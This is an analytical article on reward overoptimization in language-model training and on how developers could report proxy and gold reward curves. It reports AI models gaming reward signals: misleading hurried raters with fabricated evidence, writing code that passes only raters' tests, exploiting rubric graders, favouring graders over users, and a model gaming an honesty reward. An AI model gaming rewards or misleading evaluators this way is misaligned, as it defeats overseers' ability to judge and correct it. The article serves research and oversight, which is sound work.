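After the models were trained on human verdicts, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. Raters now judged the models' answers less accurately than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and writing slightly more tests for the programs. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the raters' tests, which it had never seen. Training on true correctness instead improved accuracy and made the models mislead raters far less often, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

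Raters' growing approval of wrong programs is a serious objection to using human ratings as a gold measure. Suppose that throughout training, 40% of programs are correct and raters approve 80% of those. If their approval of wrong programs rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, as it did in the experiment, total approval rises from 50% to 61% even though the policy has not improved.

The experiment is weaker evidence against human judgment in general. Working without a time limit, three to five people had established the correct answers for the reading task, and people had written the full test suites for the programs. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but the raters had three minutes. The study therefore shows that optimization can mislead hurried raters. Whether it can also mislead careful ones remains open, and the answer may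 differ for policies much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model.

Later work gives mixed evidence. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, but misleading language also became more common. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), by contrast, people who questioned a language model moved towards its answer less often when that answer was wrong. They spent a median of seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. The comparison between right and wrong answers is imperfect because the model sometimes argued for the right answer after guessing wrongly. According to the paper, ways of questioning that work on current models may also fail with more deceptive ones.

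### Experts, later outcomes and hidden tests

The most direct remedy is to give experts enough time, a search engine and the ability to run code. Discussion may help too. Researchers in the 2020 summarization project agreed with each other about 65–80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, but about 95% of the time after discussing it. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and this work is too expensive for thousands of comparisons at every checkpoint.

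AI assistance could make experts faster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes evidence that raters catch more bugs when they read AI-written critiques, but warns that they may struggle to check the critiques. *EduPanel* (2026) measured a related ability by planting errors in the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. An expert who relies on an AI critic may therefore miss many of its mistakes.

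Another option is to wait and see whether an answer led to a good result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings from a larger language model playing customers. A customer got a utility of −1 for buying a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

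When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and utility rose together when customers learned more about their purchase before rating the assistant. Liang and colleagues report that assistants trained this way also achieved higher satisfaction and utility with real participants.

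A late-run evaluation could use actual outcomes in the same way, since persuasive wording can't change a television's resolution after the sale. But many answers have no clear outcome, and others have outcomes that take months to appear. Outcomes also depend on luck and on what the user does, so detecting a small change in the policy may take even more observations with outcomes than with ratings.

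Hidden tests, such as those in SpecBench, are fast and inexpensive to run, and as with later outcomes, a model can't change the results by being persuasive. In one case from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed every test its human rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the suite but often failed the first test a rater tried. Hidden tests work only where people can specify correct behaviour in advance, and they would not have shown that the trained model's code was harder to read.

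### Panels of AI judges

A panel of AI judges can score open-ended answers at every checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel to track overoptimization on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. An AI grader decided which criteria an answer met, and the proxy reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

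The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the stronger grader, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

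Most runs trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, but the researchers repeated the medical run under the weak grader with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. The larger policies gave better answers, earning more reward from the panel, but exploitation grew by about as much. At all three sizes, the share of wrongly credited criteria began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak grader's reward kept rising almost to the end of each run, so it didn't indicate when to stop. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoints chosen by that reward had panel rewards between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. This small loss is consistent with the fitted curves, which are flat near their peaks, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. On HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the 7-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter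 of its gain by step 450. The 32-billion-parameter policy got its highest panel reward at its last checkpoint, so its run may have ended before the peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that doesn't require judges. They had the policy write answers after seeing the rubric, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest difference gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best. The experiments used one seed per setup, so the variation between runs is unknown.

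About 3,200 human expert labels in each subject provide some calibration for the panel. The judges scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. That is roughly the level at which human graders agree with one another. But GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader the panel was checking, also scored 80. The panel was therefore no better than that grader by the experts' standard, and their close agreement may partly reflect shared errors. The experts also labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies optimized against a grader, so the calibration doesn't cover the late-run answers, which are the most likely to mislead a judge.

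The panel's verdict also depended heavily on whether the judges had the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, which may have encouraged long answers with more false claims. A gold measure that reuses the training rubric would miss this decline, so the panel should also give an overall judgment without the rubric. Human experts would still have to confirm that judgment, since the calibration covered only individual criteria.

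Developers can combine a panel with human labels at every checkpoint. The panel judges all the comparisons, people judge a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the panel's average. This works even if the panel's errors change during training. The reduction in human labels is modest because those labels are noisy. If panel and human verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the best version of this correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ². Two human raters in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues had a correlation of 0.63. A panel that matched people equally well would reduce the labels needed per checkpoint by 40%, from 4,900 to about 3,000. The correction does not remove people's own errors.

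### Testing the judges against hidden tests

Researchers could find out which judges remain reliable by using programming problems with hidden tests thorough enough to show whether each checkpoint's programs are correct. They would train a policy against two simple tests, as in the 2024 experiment, and save five checkpoints from the start of training to well past the peak in the pass rate on the hidden tests. Students with ten minutes, experts with no time limit and a panel of AI judges would then assess the same programs.

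Detecting a rise in wrongly approved programs from 30% to 40% takes about 360 faulty programs per checkpoint. Adding an equal number of correct programs, so that judges can't succeed by rejecting everything, brings the total to 3,600 judgments for each group. At $9 per judgment, the students would cost at most $32,000. The experts would cost $360,000 if each judgment takes an hour at $100 per hour.

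If the students approve more faulty programs as training continues but the experts do not, a developer could use careful expert judgment as the gold measure, at least for programs of similar difficulty. If the experts also approve more faulty programs, higher human approval late in a run could reflect persuasion as easily as quality. Researchers should repeat the experiment with a much larger policy, because experts who catch a small model's mistakes may miss those of a stronger one.

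## Why the data are scarce outside frontier laboratories

Some of the experiments described so far would fit within a university grant, yet nobody has published them. The cost of compute, which researchers usually blame, can't be the whole explanation, because a useful test of the fitted curves needs far less compute than a frontier run. Khatri and colleagues complain that progress in reinforcement learning depends on large experiments that shut out most academics. Several of them belonged to universities and did the work for their 400,000-GPU-hour study at Meta. *SimHack*'s first author, from the University of Illinois, did that work at Google Research.

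### The price of a sweep

A modest version of the sweep described earlier could train the six dense Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, against one reward model, with five seeds each. In *SimHack*, a 200-step run of a 4-billion-parameter policy took 49 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 12.25 GPU-hours per billion parameters. The latest peaks that Raychev and colleagues observed came near step 460. A run needs about twice as many steps as it takes to reach the peak, so 1,000 steps should be enough. If compute rises in proportion to policy size and steps, the 30 runs need

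5 × (0.6 + 1.7 + 4 + 8 + 14 + 32) × 12.25 × (1,000/200) ≈ 18,500 GPU-hours

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for the H100, the faster successor to the A100. Customers paid $2.74 an hour according to one index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices, 18,500 GPU-hours cost $51,000 to $65,000. An H100 would finish the work in fewer hours, so these figures are probably too high. Adding 50% for training the reward model, scoring answers, tuning and crashed runs brings the total to between $76,000 and $98,000.

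The training recipe changes the price far more than the choice of rental company. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for each comparison run with an 8-billion-parameter policy. Their default step covers 768 attempts, three times as many as in *SimHack*, and each attempt can contain about 14,000 tokens of reasoning and solution. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the GB200 from $6.22 an hour. The table applies both recipes to the modest sweep and to the full 64-run sweep, without the extra half.

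| Sweep | Programming recipe (*SimHack*) | Long-reasoning recipe (Khatri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs, policies up to 32 billion parameters | 18,500 GPU-hours, $51,000–65,000 | 603,000 GPU-hours, $3.8 million |
| 64 runs, policies up to 300 billion parameters | 148,000 GPU-hours, $400,000–520,000 | 4.8 million GPU-hours, $30 million |

The figures in the right-hand column may be too low because they use the cheapest listing. The same site lists an H100 from $0.158 an hour, about a seventeenth of the transaction price, so its lowest prices are a poor guide to the cost of a long contract.

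Compute therefore explains why no university has run a full sweep with long reasoning, but not why the modest sweep is missing too. The 325 runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $25,000 at the H100 transaction price, and academic groups can raise about that much.

### Compute per unit of gain

Longer runs are harder for outsiders than larger policies, because reinforcement learning improves performance so little for each increase in compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimated these gains in November 2025 from charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, giving a model 100 times as many tokens per answer typically raised its score from 20% to 80%. The same rise took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Across the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the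 score from about 26% to 88%.

That is roughly 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If it costs $100 to reach 20%, it costs $1 million to reach 80%, and a group with $10,000 would see only half of the rise. Ord also estimates that the leading developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold. This was cheap for them because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of their total training budget, but outsiders have no comparable budget.

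The estimate comes mostly from one company's results on one benchmark, and a benchmark score isn't gold reward. It also predates a year of rapid progress, in which developers may have found recipes that get more from each unit of compute. But even if the true figure is 1,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold, few academic groups could follow one recipe over the whole range.

### Labels, rewards and tasks

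Using human ratings as the gold measure for the 64-run sweep would cost about $11 million, over 20 times the cost of its GPU-hours under the cheaper recipe. But researchers can answer most questions about the shape of the curve and the location of its peak with a gold reward model or hidden tests, so the cost of labels is the main obstacle only to finding out whether people's judgments follow the same curve.

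Outsiders can't buy the rewards and tasks that developers use in production. Even developers who release a model's weights usually keep the training prompts, graders and environments private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Academic experiments therefore use public material such as LeetCode problems and Reddit posts.

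The coefficient β depends on the flaws in a particular proxy. A sweep on LeetCode problems could therefore show that the curve keeps its form as policies grow, but even with more compute it would give little evidence of where gold reward peaks on a company's own mix of tasks.

### What developers disclose

Developers keep much of the existing data secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's first chart of o1's progress during training had no numbers on its compute axis. Ord could still estimate the slope because the axis was visibly logarithmic and covered a 100-fold range. A later version of the chart with relative numbers confirmed the range. Ord could not check whether other companies' models follow the same trend, because developers often treat training curves as confidential.

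The most systematic evidence on disclosure is an annual index that scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Companies averaged 26% on the nine indicators about compute, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on them. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. About half of the 13 companies described their training stages and the objective of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions.

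The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote all but nine of the 100 indicators, made several stricter, and scored a different set of companies. But other evidence points to a real decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

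A company could score all 100 points on this index without publishing the missing data, because none of the indicators requires a training curve, a reward design or a comparison of proxy and gold reward. IBM, an unusually open developer, scored 95. It broke down the estimated $10 million cost of its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments, but that model is far smaller than frontier models.

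Some information now reaches evaluators or governments without reaching the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The report concerns the effects of models after release, but private disclosure of training data would likewise prevent independent researchers from refitting the curves or testing a rival formula.

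### Stopping before the peak

Developers may not have the data to keep secret, because they have little reason to collect gold curves that extend past the peak. A company wants the best checkpoint, so it stops or changes a run when quality levels off. Ord's slope implies that doubling reinforcement learning compute adds about 4.5 points on AIME while the reward still tracks quality, but further training past the peak makes the model worse. A developer would have to treat the extra steps as research and run them on chips that could otherwise be used to improve a product.

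Developers do sometimes fund this kind of research. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-sized model on 80 hackable environments to find out how a model trained without the usual protections would behave, and the work had no product purpose. Leading laboratories can therefore afford such experiments, so a lack of incentive is a more plausible explanation for the scarce data than a shortage of chips.

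### Rollbacks and repairs

Anthropic's account of 31 August 2026 suggests that a laboratory's own records of its largest runs may be hard to use. Anthropic carried out a three-day rollback of Claude Mythos Preview in February because the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

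By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in the production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and required each one to pass a new certification after repair. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer, so the recorded recipe for those runs didn't match how the model was actually trained.

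Rolling back a run that has begun to overoptimize is sensible engineering, but it removes the data that a scaling law needs. Statisticians call an observation censored when they stop watching before the event they are studying happens. Standard methods can correct for censoring if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the event, as when a budget runs out. Rollbacks don't meet this condition, because developers make them in response to overoptimization.

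Ten hypothetical training runs each keep 100 days of training, not counting deleted days. In six of them, the developer notices hacking once, deletes the three most recent days and fixes the environment. The surviving record contains 1,000 days and no hacking, so an analyst who saw only that record would conclude, with 95% confidence, that hacking starts less often than once every 333 days. With the 18 deleted days included, hacking started six times in 1,018 days, or about once every 170 days.

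Abandoning bad runs distorts the smooth curves in a similar way. Suppose, with invented values, that α = 1 and β is 0.45 in half of a developer's runs and 0.35 in the rest. Gold reward peaks at about 12 nats in the first group and 41 in the second. If the developer abandons every run in which quality falls before 25 nats, only the second group remains. A forecast from the remaining runs puts the next peak at 41 nats, whereas the average β of all the runs gives 20, so the developer would train too far.

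Repairs cause a different problem because they change the proxy in the middle of the curve. If a policy earns full marks by cheating on a tenth of its tasks, and the developer fixes those tasks, average proxy reward can fall by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 even though the policy has not changed. The steps before and after the repair have different values of α and β, so fitting one curve to both produces coefficients that fit neither part. An analyst could fit the two parts separately if the log recorded every repair, but some flaws would remain after the repair. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

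This is one company's experience with production runs. Anthropic may have kept the discarded checkpoints, and laboratories surely run many smaller controlled experiments that could supply clean reference runs. But the large target run, which outsiders can't reproduce, is the most likely to contain rollbacks and repairs.

### Open models, cheap testbeds and shared logs

Outsiders can easily get capable policies. Mozilla puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. Outsiders could use open weights to test whether the 2022 formulas hold for policies far more capable than those of 2022. But most released models have already been through reinforcement learning, so an outsider who starts from one measures d from a policy that has already moved an unknown distance. Starting from a base model, which has only been pre-trained, avoids this problem. The experiment still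 would not show whether a company's private rewards produce the same coefficients.

Small testbeds are good for questions that need many repetitions. Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter model to exploit a planted reward in 30 minutes for $0.64. It released the environment and, in May 2026, began offering free runs to people who publish a new environment and a hypothesis. At that price, 1,000 runs would cost $640 and would be enough to measure how much the onset of exploitation varies between seeds.

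The same testbed could show how badly rollbacks bias a forecast. Researchers would run 1,000 seeds to the end, then, in half of the logs, delete the steps after hacking appears, as a developer would. They would fit a forecast to the edited logs and test it on the complete ones. If a statistical correction recovered the true onset dates here, it would be worth trying on a laboratory's records. However, a planted keyword is much simpler than an accidental loophole, and a 1-billion-parameter model can't show how the bias changes with scale.

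Shared logs spare other groups the cost of training. Deng and colleagues plan to release the data from *SimHack*, including the attempts, rewards and detected hacks at each of more than 75,000 training steps. Other researchers could use the data to test rival forecasts of onset. They could also score the saved answers with a new gold measure to produce gold curves. To plot those curves against KL divergence, they would also need the probability of each answer under the trained and starting policies. The logs cover only two policy sizes and one type of task, which isn't enough to establish how the curves change with policy size.

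A public supercomputer could supply the compute for a larger test. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The figures that Khatri and colleagues cite for DeepSeek imply about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pre-training, 18 times the 148,000 that the full sweep needs under the recipe that uses less compute. A fully documented model would also make a good starting policy, because researchers could check whether its training data already contained examples of cheating. The Swiss model is a precedent for public funding of model training, but a sweep would need its own allocation of computing time, and the rewards would still have to come from public tasks.

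## What developers could report

Anyone with enough compute can run a sweep on public tasks, but only developers have data from their own largest runs. They could let outsiders test a forecast on those data, without publishing a training recipe, by reporting seven items for each large run. No existing standard includes all seven, so this list is a proposal.

| Item | What the developer reports | What readers can infer |
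|---|---|---|
| Scores | Proxy and gold reward at checkpoints fixed in advance | Whether gold reward levelled off or fell while proxy reward rose |
| Distance | KL divergence from the starting policy, the estimator and the average answer length | Whether runs with different lengths or penalties followed the same curve |
| Effort | Steps, and compute relative to the main run | How much training a good forecast would have saved |
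| Gold labels | Their number and source, and any use of them in training | The random error in each gold score, and whether the measure stayed independent |
| Repeats | Seeds and side branches | Whether a forecast missed by more than runs normally vary |
| Interventions | Every rollback and reward change, with scores before and after | How often hacking started, and where a new curve has to begin |
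| Forecasts | Every prediction sealed before the run, with its error | Whether the small-run formula transferred |

Developers should fix the checkpoints before the run, because otherwise they could leave out the ones where gold reward dipped.

A reported KL distance is ambiguous unless the developer also states the estimator and the answer length. Training logs often give an average per token, whereas the 2022 formulas use the divergence of whole answers. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token is about 25 nats for a 500-token answer and 50 for a 1,000-token answer, so a policy whose answers grow longer can move much further from its start while the logged figure stays the same. The estimator matters because, if q and p are a token's probabilities under the trained and starting policies, the average of log(q/p) is correct in the long run but can be negative in a small sample. Adding p/q − 1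 for each token keeps every term at zero or above without changing the expected value.

Reporting the number of gold labels would let readers judge how small a decline they can trust. If two checkpoints are tested on separate sets of 500 problems and each passes about 60%, a drop of 3 percentage points between them is no more than one standard error of the difference.

When a developer changes the reward, the most useful extra measurement is to score the last checkpoint before the change with both the old and the new reward. This measurement also takes the least work. The policy is the same in both cases, so any difference in score comes from the reward alone.

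### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer seals a forecast of the gold reward peak, trains the main run to the predicted distance, then trains a copy to twice that distance. The developer divides distance (d) and gold reward by their forecast values at the peak, so the forecast peak has a gold reward of 1 at distance 1. Steps, compute and proxy reward are relative to their values at the end of the main run.

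| Distance | Steps | Compute | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 19% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 47% | 43% | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 73% | 70% | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 1.00 (main run ends) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1.25 | 128% | 135% | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 1.50 | 157% | 172% | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 218% | 255% | 1.38 | 0.90 |

The other entries are short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
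| Distance | KL summed over each answer's tokens, 4,000 answers per checkpoint, average length 900 tokens |
| Gold labels | Hidden tests on 2,000 problems, never used in training; standard error 0.02 per score |
| Repeats | One main run and one branch; peak distance varied by 15% (one standard deviation) between seeds in the reference runs |
| Interventions | One rollback at distance 0.6, discarding 3% of steps, followed by a repair to the tests. In the discarded steps, proxy reward rose by 0.05 and gold reward fell by 0.09 |
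| Forecasts | Formula: distance 1, height 1. Rival, copied from the largest reference runs: distance 0.80, height 0.87 |

The fall from 1.10 to 1.07 is only about one standard error of the difference, too small to establish a decline, but the fall to 0.90 is seven standard errors. Fitting the reinforcement learning formula to all seven checkpoints puts the peak at distance 1.20, with a standard error of 0.02, and height 1.10. The true peak was therefore 20% further than forecast, which is little more than the normal variation between seeds. Stopping at the forecast distance gave up 1.5% of the peak gold reward, and stopping at the rival's would have given up 6%.

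Only the rollback entry tells readers that the policy found an exploit about halfway through the main run and that the developer removed it.

### What recent safety documents contain

Developers' recent safety documents concentrate on how models behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also addresses training, judging it "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training processes produced unknown, pervasive misalignment. Gold and proxy curves would be relevant evidence for that claim, but no heading in the report's misalignment section is about scores over the course of a run. The section lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which could also invalidate the fitted curves.

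In September, Anthropic came closer to describing a training curve in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examines cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests. One cause was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic found examples of this in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but their rate did not increase over training.

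To judge a finding like that, readers need the rate at each checkpoint and the number of transcripts behind it. With 1,000 transcripts per checkpoint, a rise from 1% to 1.5% would be only about one standard error. Anthropic could use much larger samples. In its search for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. Anthropic also promises a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour beyond its system cards, the safety documents for new models. The seven items would fit that process, and Anthropic's August account of a rollback already covers part of the interventions item.

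OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, these compared the model with pre-release checkpoints on deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions a more relevant result from earlier work with OpenAI, that models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. This published result tracks a leading developer's models over training, but it measures what the models pursue rather than gold reward, which could still have been rising.

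OpenAI evidently collects some of the necessary data. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training among its main methods.

### Trade secrets and help to competitors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A raw gold curve could also help other developers by showing them how far a training recipe can go before quality falls.

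Normalized axes like those in the example would hide most of this information. Suppose the developer divides distance by a secret number s and gold reward by a secret number k, and publishes x = d/s. The reinforcement learning formula becomes

R/k = x(α′ − β′ log x)

with β′ = sβ/k and α′/β′ = α/β − log s. The curve keeps its form, so readers can still test it. They can also calculate the ratio of the actual peak distance to the predicted one, because s cancels, and the share of gold reward lost by stopping early. They can't recover α/β or the KL divergence at the peak without knowing s. The starting policy has to stay at zero, since a secret shift in the gold scores would add a third unknown to the fit.

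Relative compute works for the same reason. The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted includes compute only in the ratio C_mid/C, so changing the unit affects neither the ceiling nor the steepness.

Publishing ratios while withholding the underlying evidence has a precedent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was able to publish its estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

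Normalization prevents readers from comparing two developers' peaks, or fitting a trend across companies, until the developers release s and k. They could do so after a delay of, say, twelve months. That is three times the gap that Mozilla estimates between open and closed models, so s and k would probably have lost most of their commercial value by then. An auditor could see the raw values immediately. The normalized results would still leak some information, since rivals could infer from a peak much later than forecast that the recipe is worth running for longer.

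### Pressure to make the curve look good

Once outsiders compare gold curves, developers have a reason to improve the curve without improving the model. They could do this without falsifying anything, by scoring a checkpoint with several gold measures and publishing only the most favourable score. With five equally noisy measures, the published score would be too high by 1.16 standard errors on average.

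Developers can also word a result so that readers can't tell how close it is to a threshold. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording could be accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. This is harder to do when a developer has to publish a number with its error.

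Developers could make selective reporting riskier by publishing a hash of the scores for every checkpoint before an audit. An auditor would then choose some checkpoints at random and score them again on new prompts. If a developer had substantially altered the scores of 4 checkpoints out of 40, rescoring 10 would have a 70% chance of including at least one of them, and rescoring 20 would have a 95% chance. With 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, rescoring 20 would require 40,000 answers, fewer than Xiaomi's larger model generates in two training steps.

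If readers judge developers by how little gold reward falls, developers will end their side branches early. Readers could instead compare the forecast's error with that of a simple baseline forecast, so that a steep decline counts as a success if the developer predicted it.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Developers have recently let outside assessors work inside their companies, and these assessors are the obvious candidates for auditors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let embedded evaluators assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of OpenAI's terms.

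| Assessor | Training information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can't veto them but can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions during training | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
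| Transluce at OpenAI | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can ask for other redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

None of these announcements commits anyone to producing a curve of proxy and gold reward. METR's work at OpenAI comes closest because METR could sample several checkpoints of a frontier run and measure how often each one misbehaves. That would produce a curve for misbehaviour, and METR could use the same access to measure gold reward if OpenAI agreed to widen the scope. Apollo's access to intervention records might cover rollbacks and reward changes. METR's broader access at Anthropic could in principle include everything on the list, but Anthropic is least willing to publish compute and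 training details.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the non-profit can publish only results about released models, which would be a serious obstacle. A side branch trained past the peak is never released, and neither are most checkpoints before the peak. An auditor could therefore measure the whole gold curve but publish only the point for the released model. The full findings still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined, so readers would at least learn if OpenAI had refused to share reward data.

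Critics consider the OpenAI programme too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access may prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. An audit of gold scores would depend less on talking to employees, because the auditor could recompute the scores from checkpoints. But a formal record can easily omit rollbacks, and employees may be the only people who can point out a missing one.

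Auditors may also lack independence. Gyges argues that METR can't act as a real check on Anthropic because it has social ties to AI companies' staff, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are good reasons to use more than one auditor and to publish enough for others to repeat the calculations. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

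METR's October review of the same report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and it made no redactions. The reviewers could find gaps in Anthropic's argument, but without access to training records they could not have recalculated a gold score or discovered a rollback that the report left out.

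A common template would also be practical across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, so delayed release would fit existing practice.

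### Legal duties and pending bills

Neither EU nor Californian law requires the proposed report. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring information about the reward. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, what they designed the model to optimize, the compute they used and the training time. For models that pose systemic risk, the documentation must also cover evaluation results and any alignment or fine-tuning. Developers must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but don't have to publish it. The act therefore covers total compute and a description of the reward, but doesn't specifically require scores by checkpoint, KL divergence, rollbacks or forecasts.

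California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as such an incident if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, but ordinary reward hacking during training would not.

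California's rule on redactions would suit training curves. Developers can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. If they treated s and k this way, an auditor could still check the raw curve during those five years.

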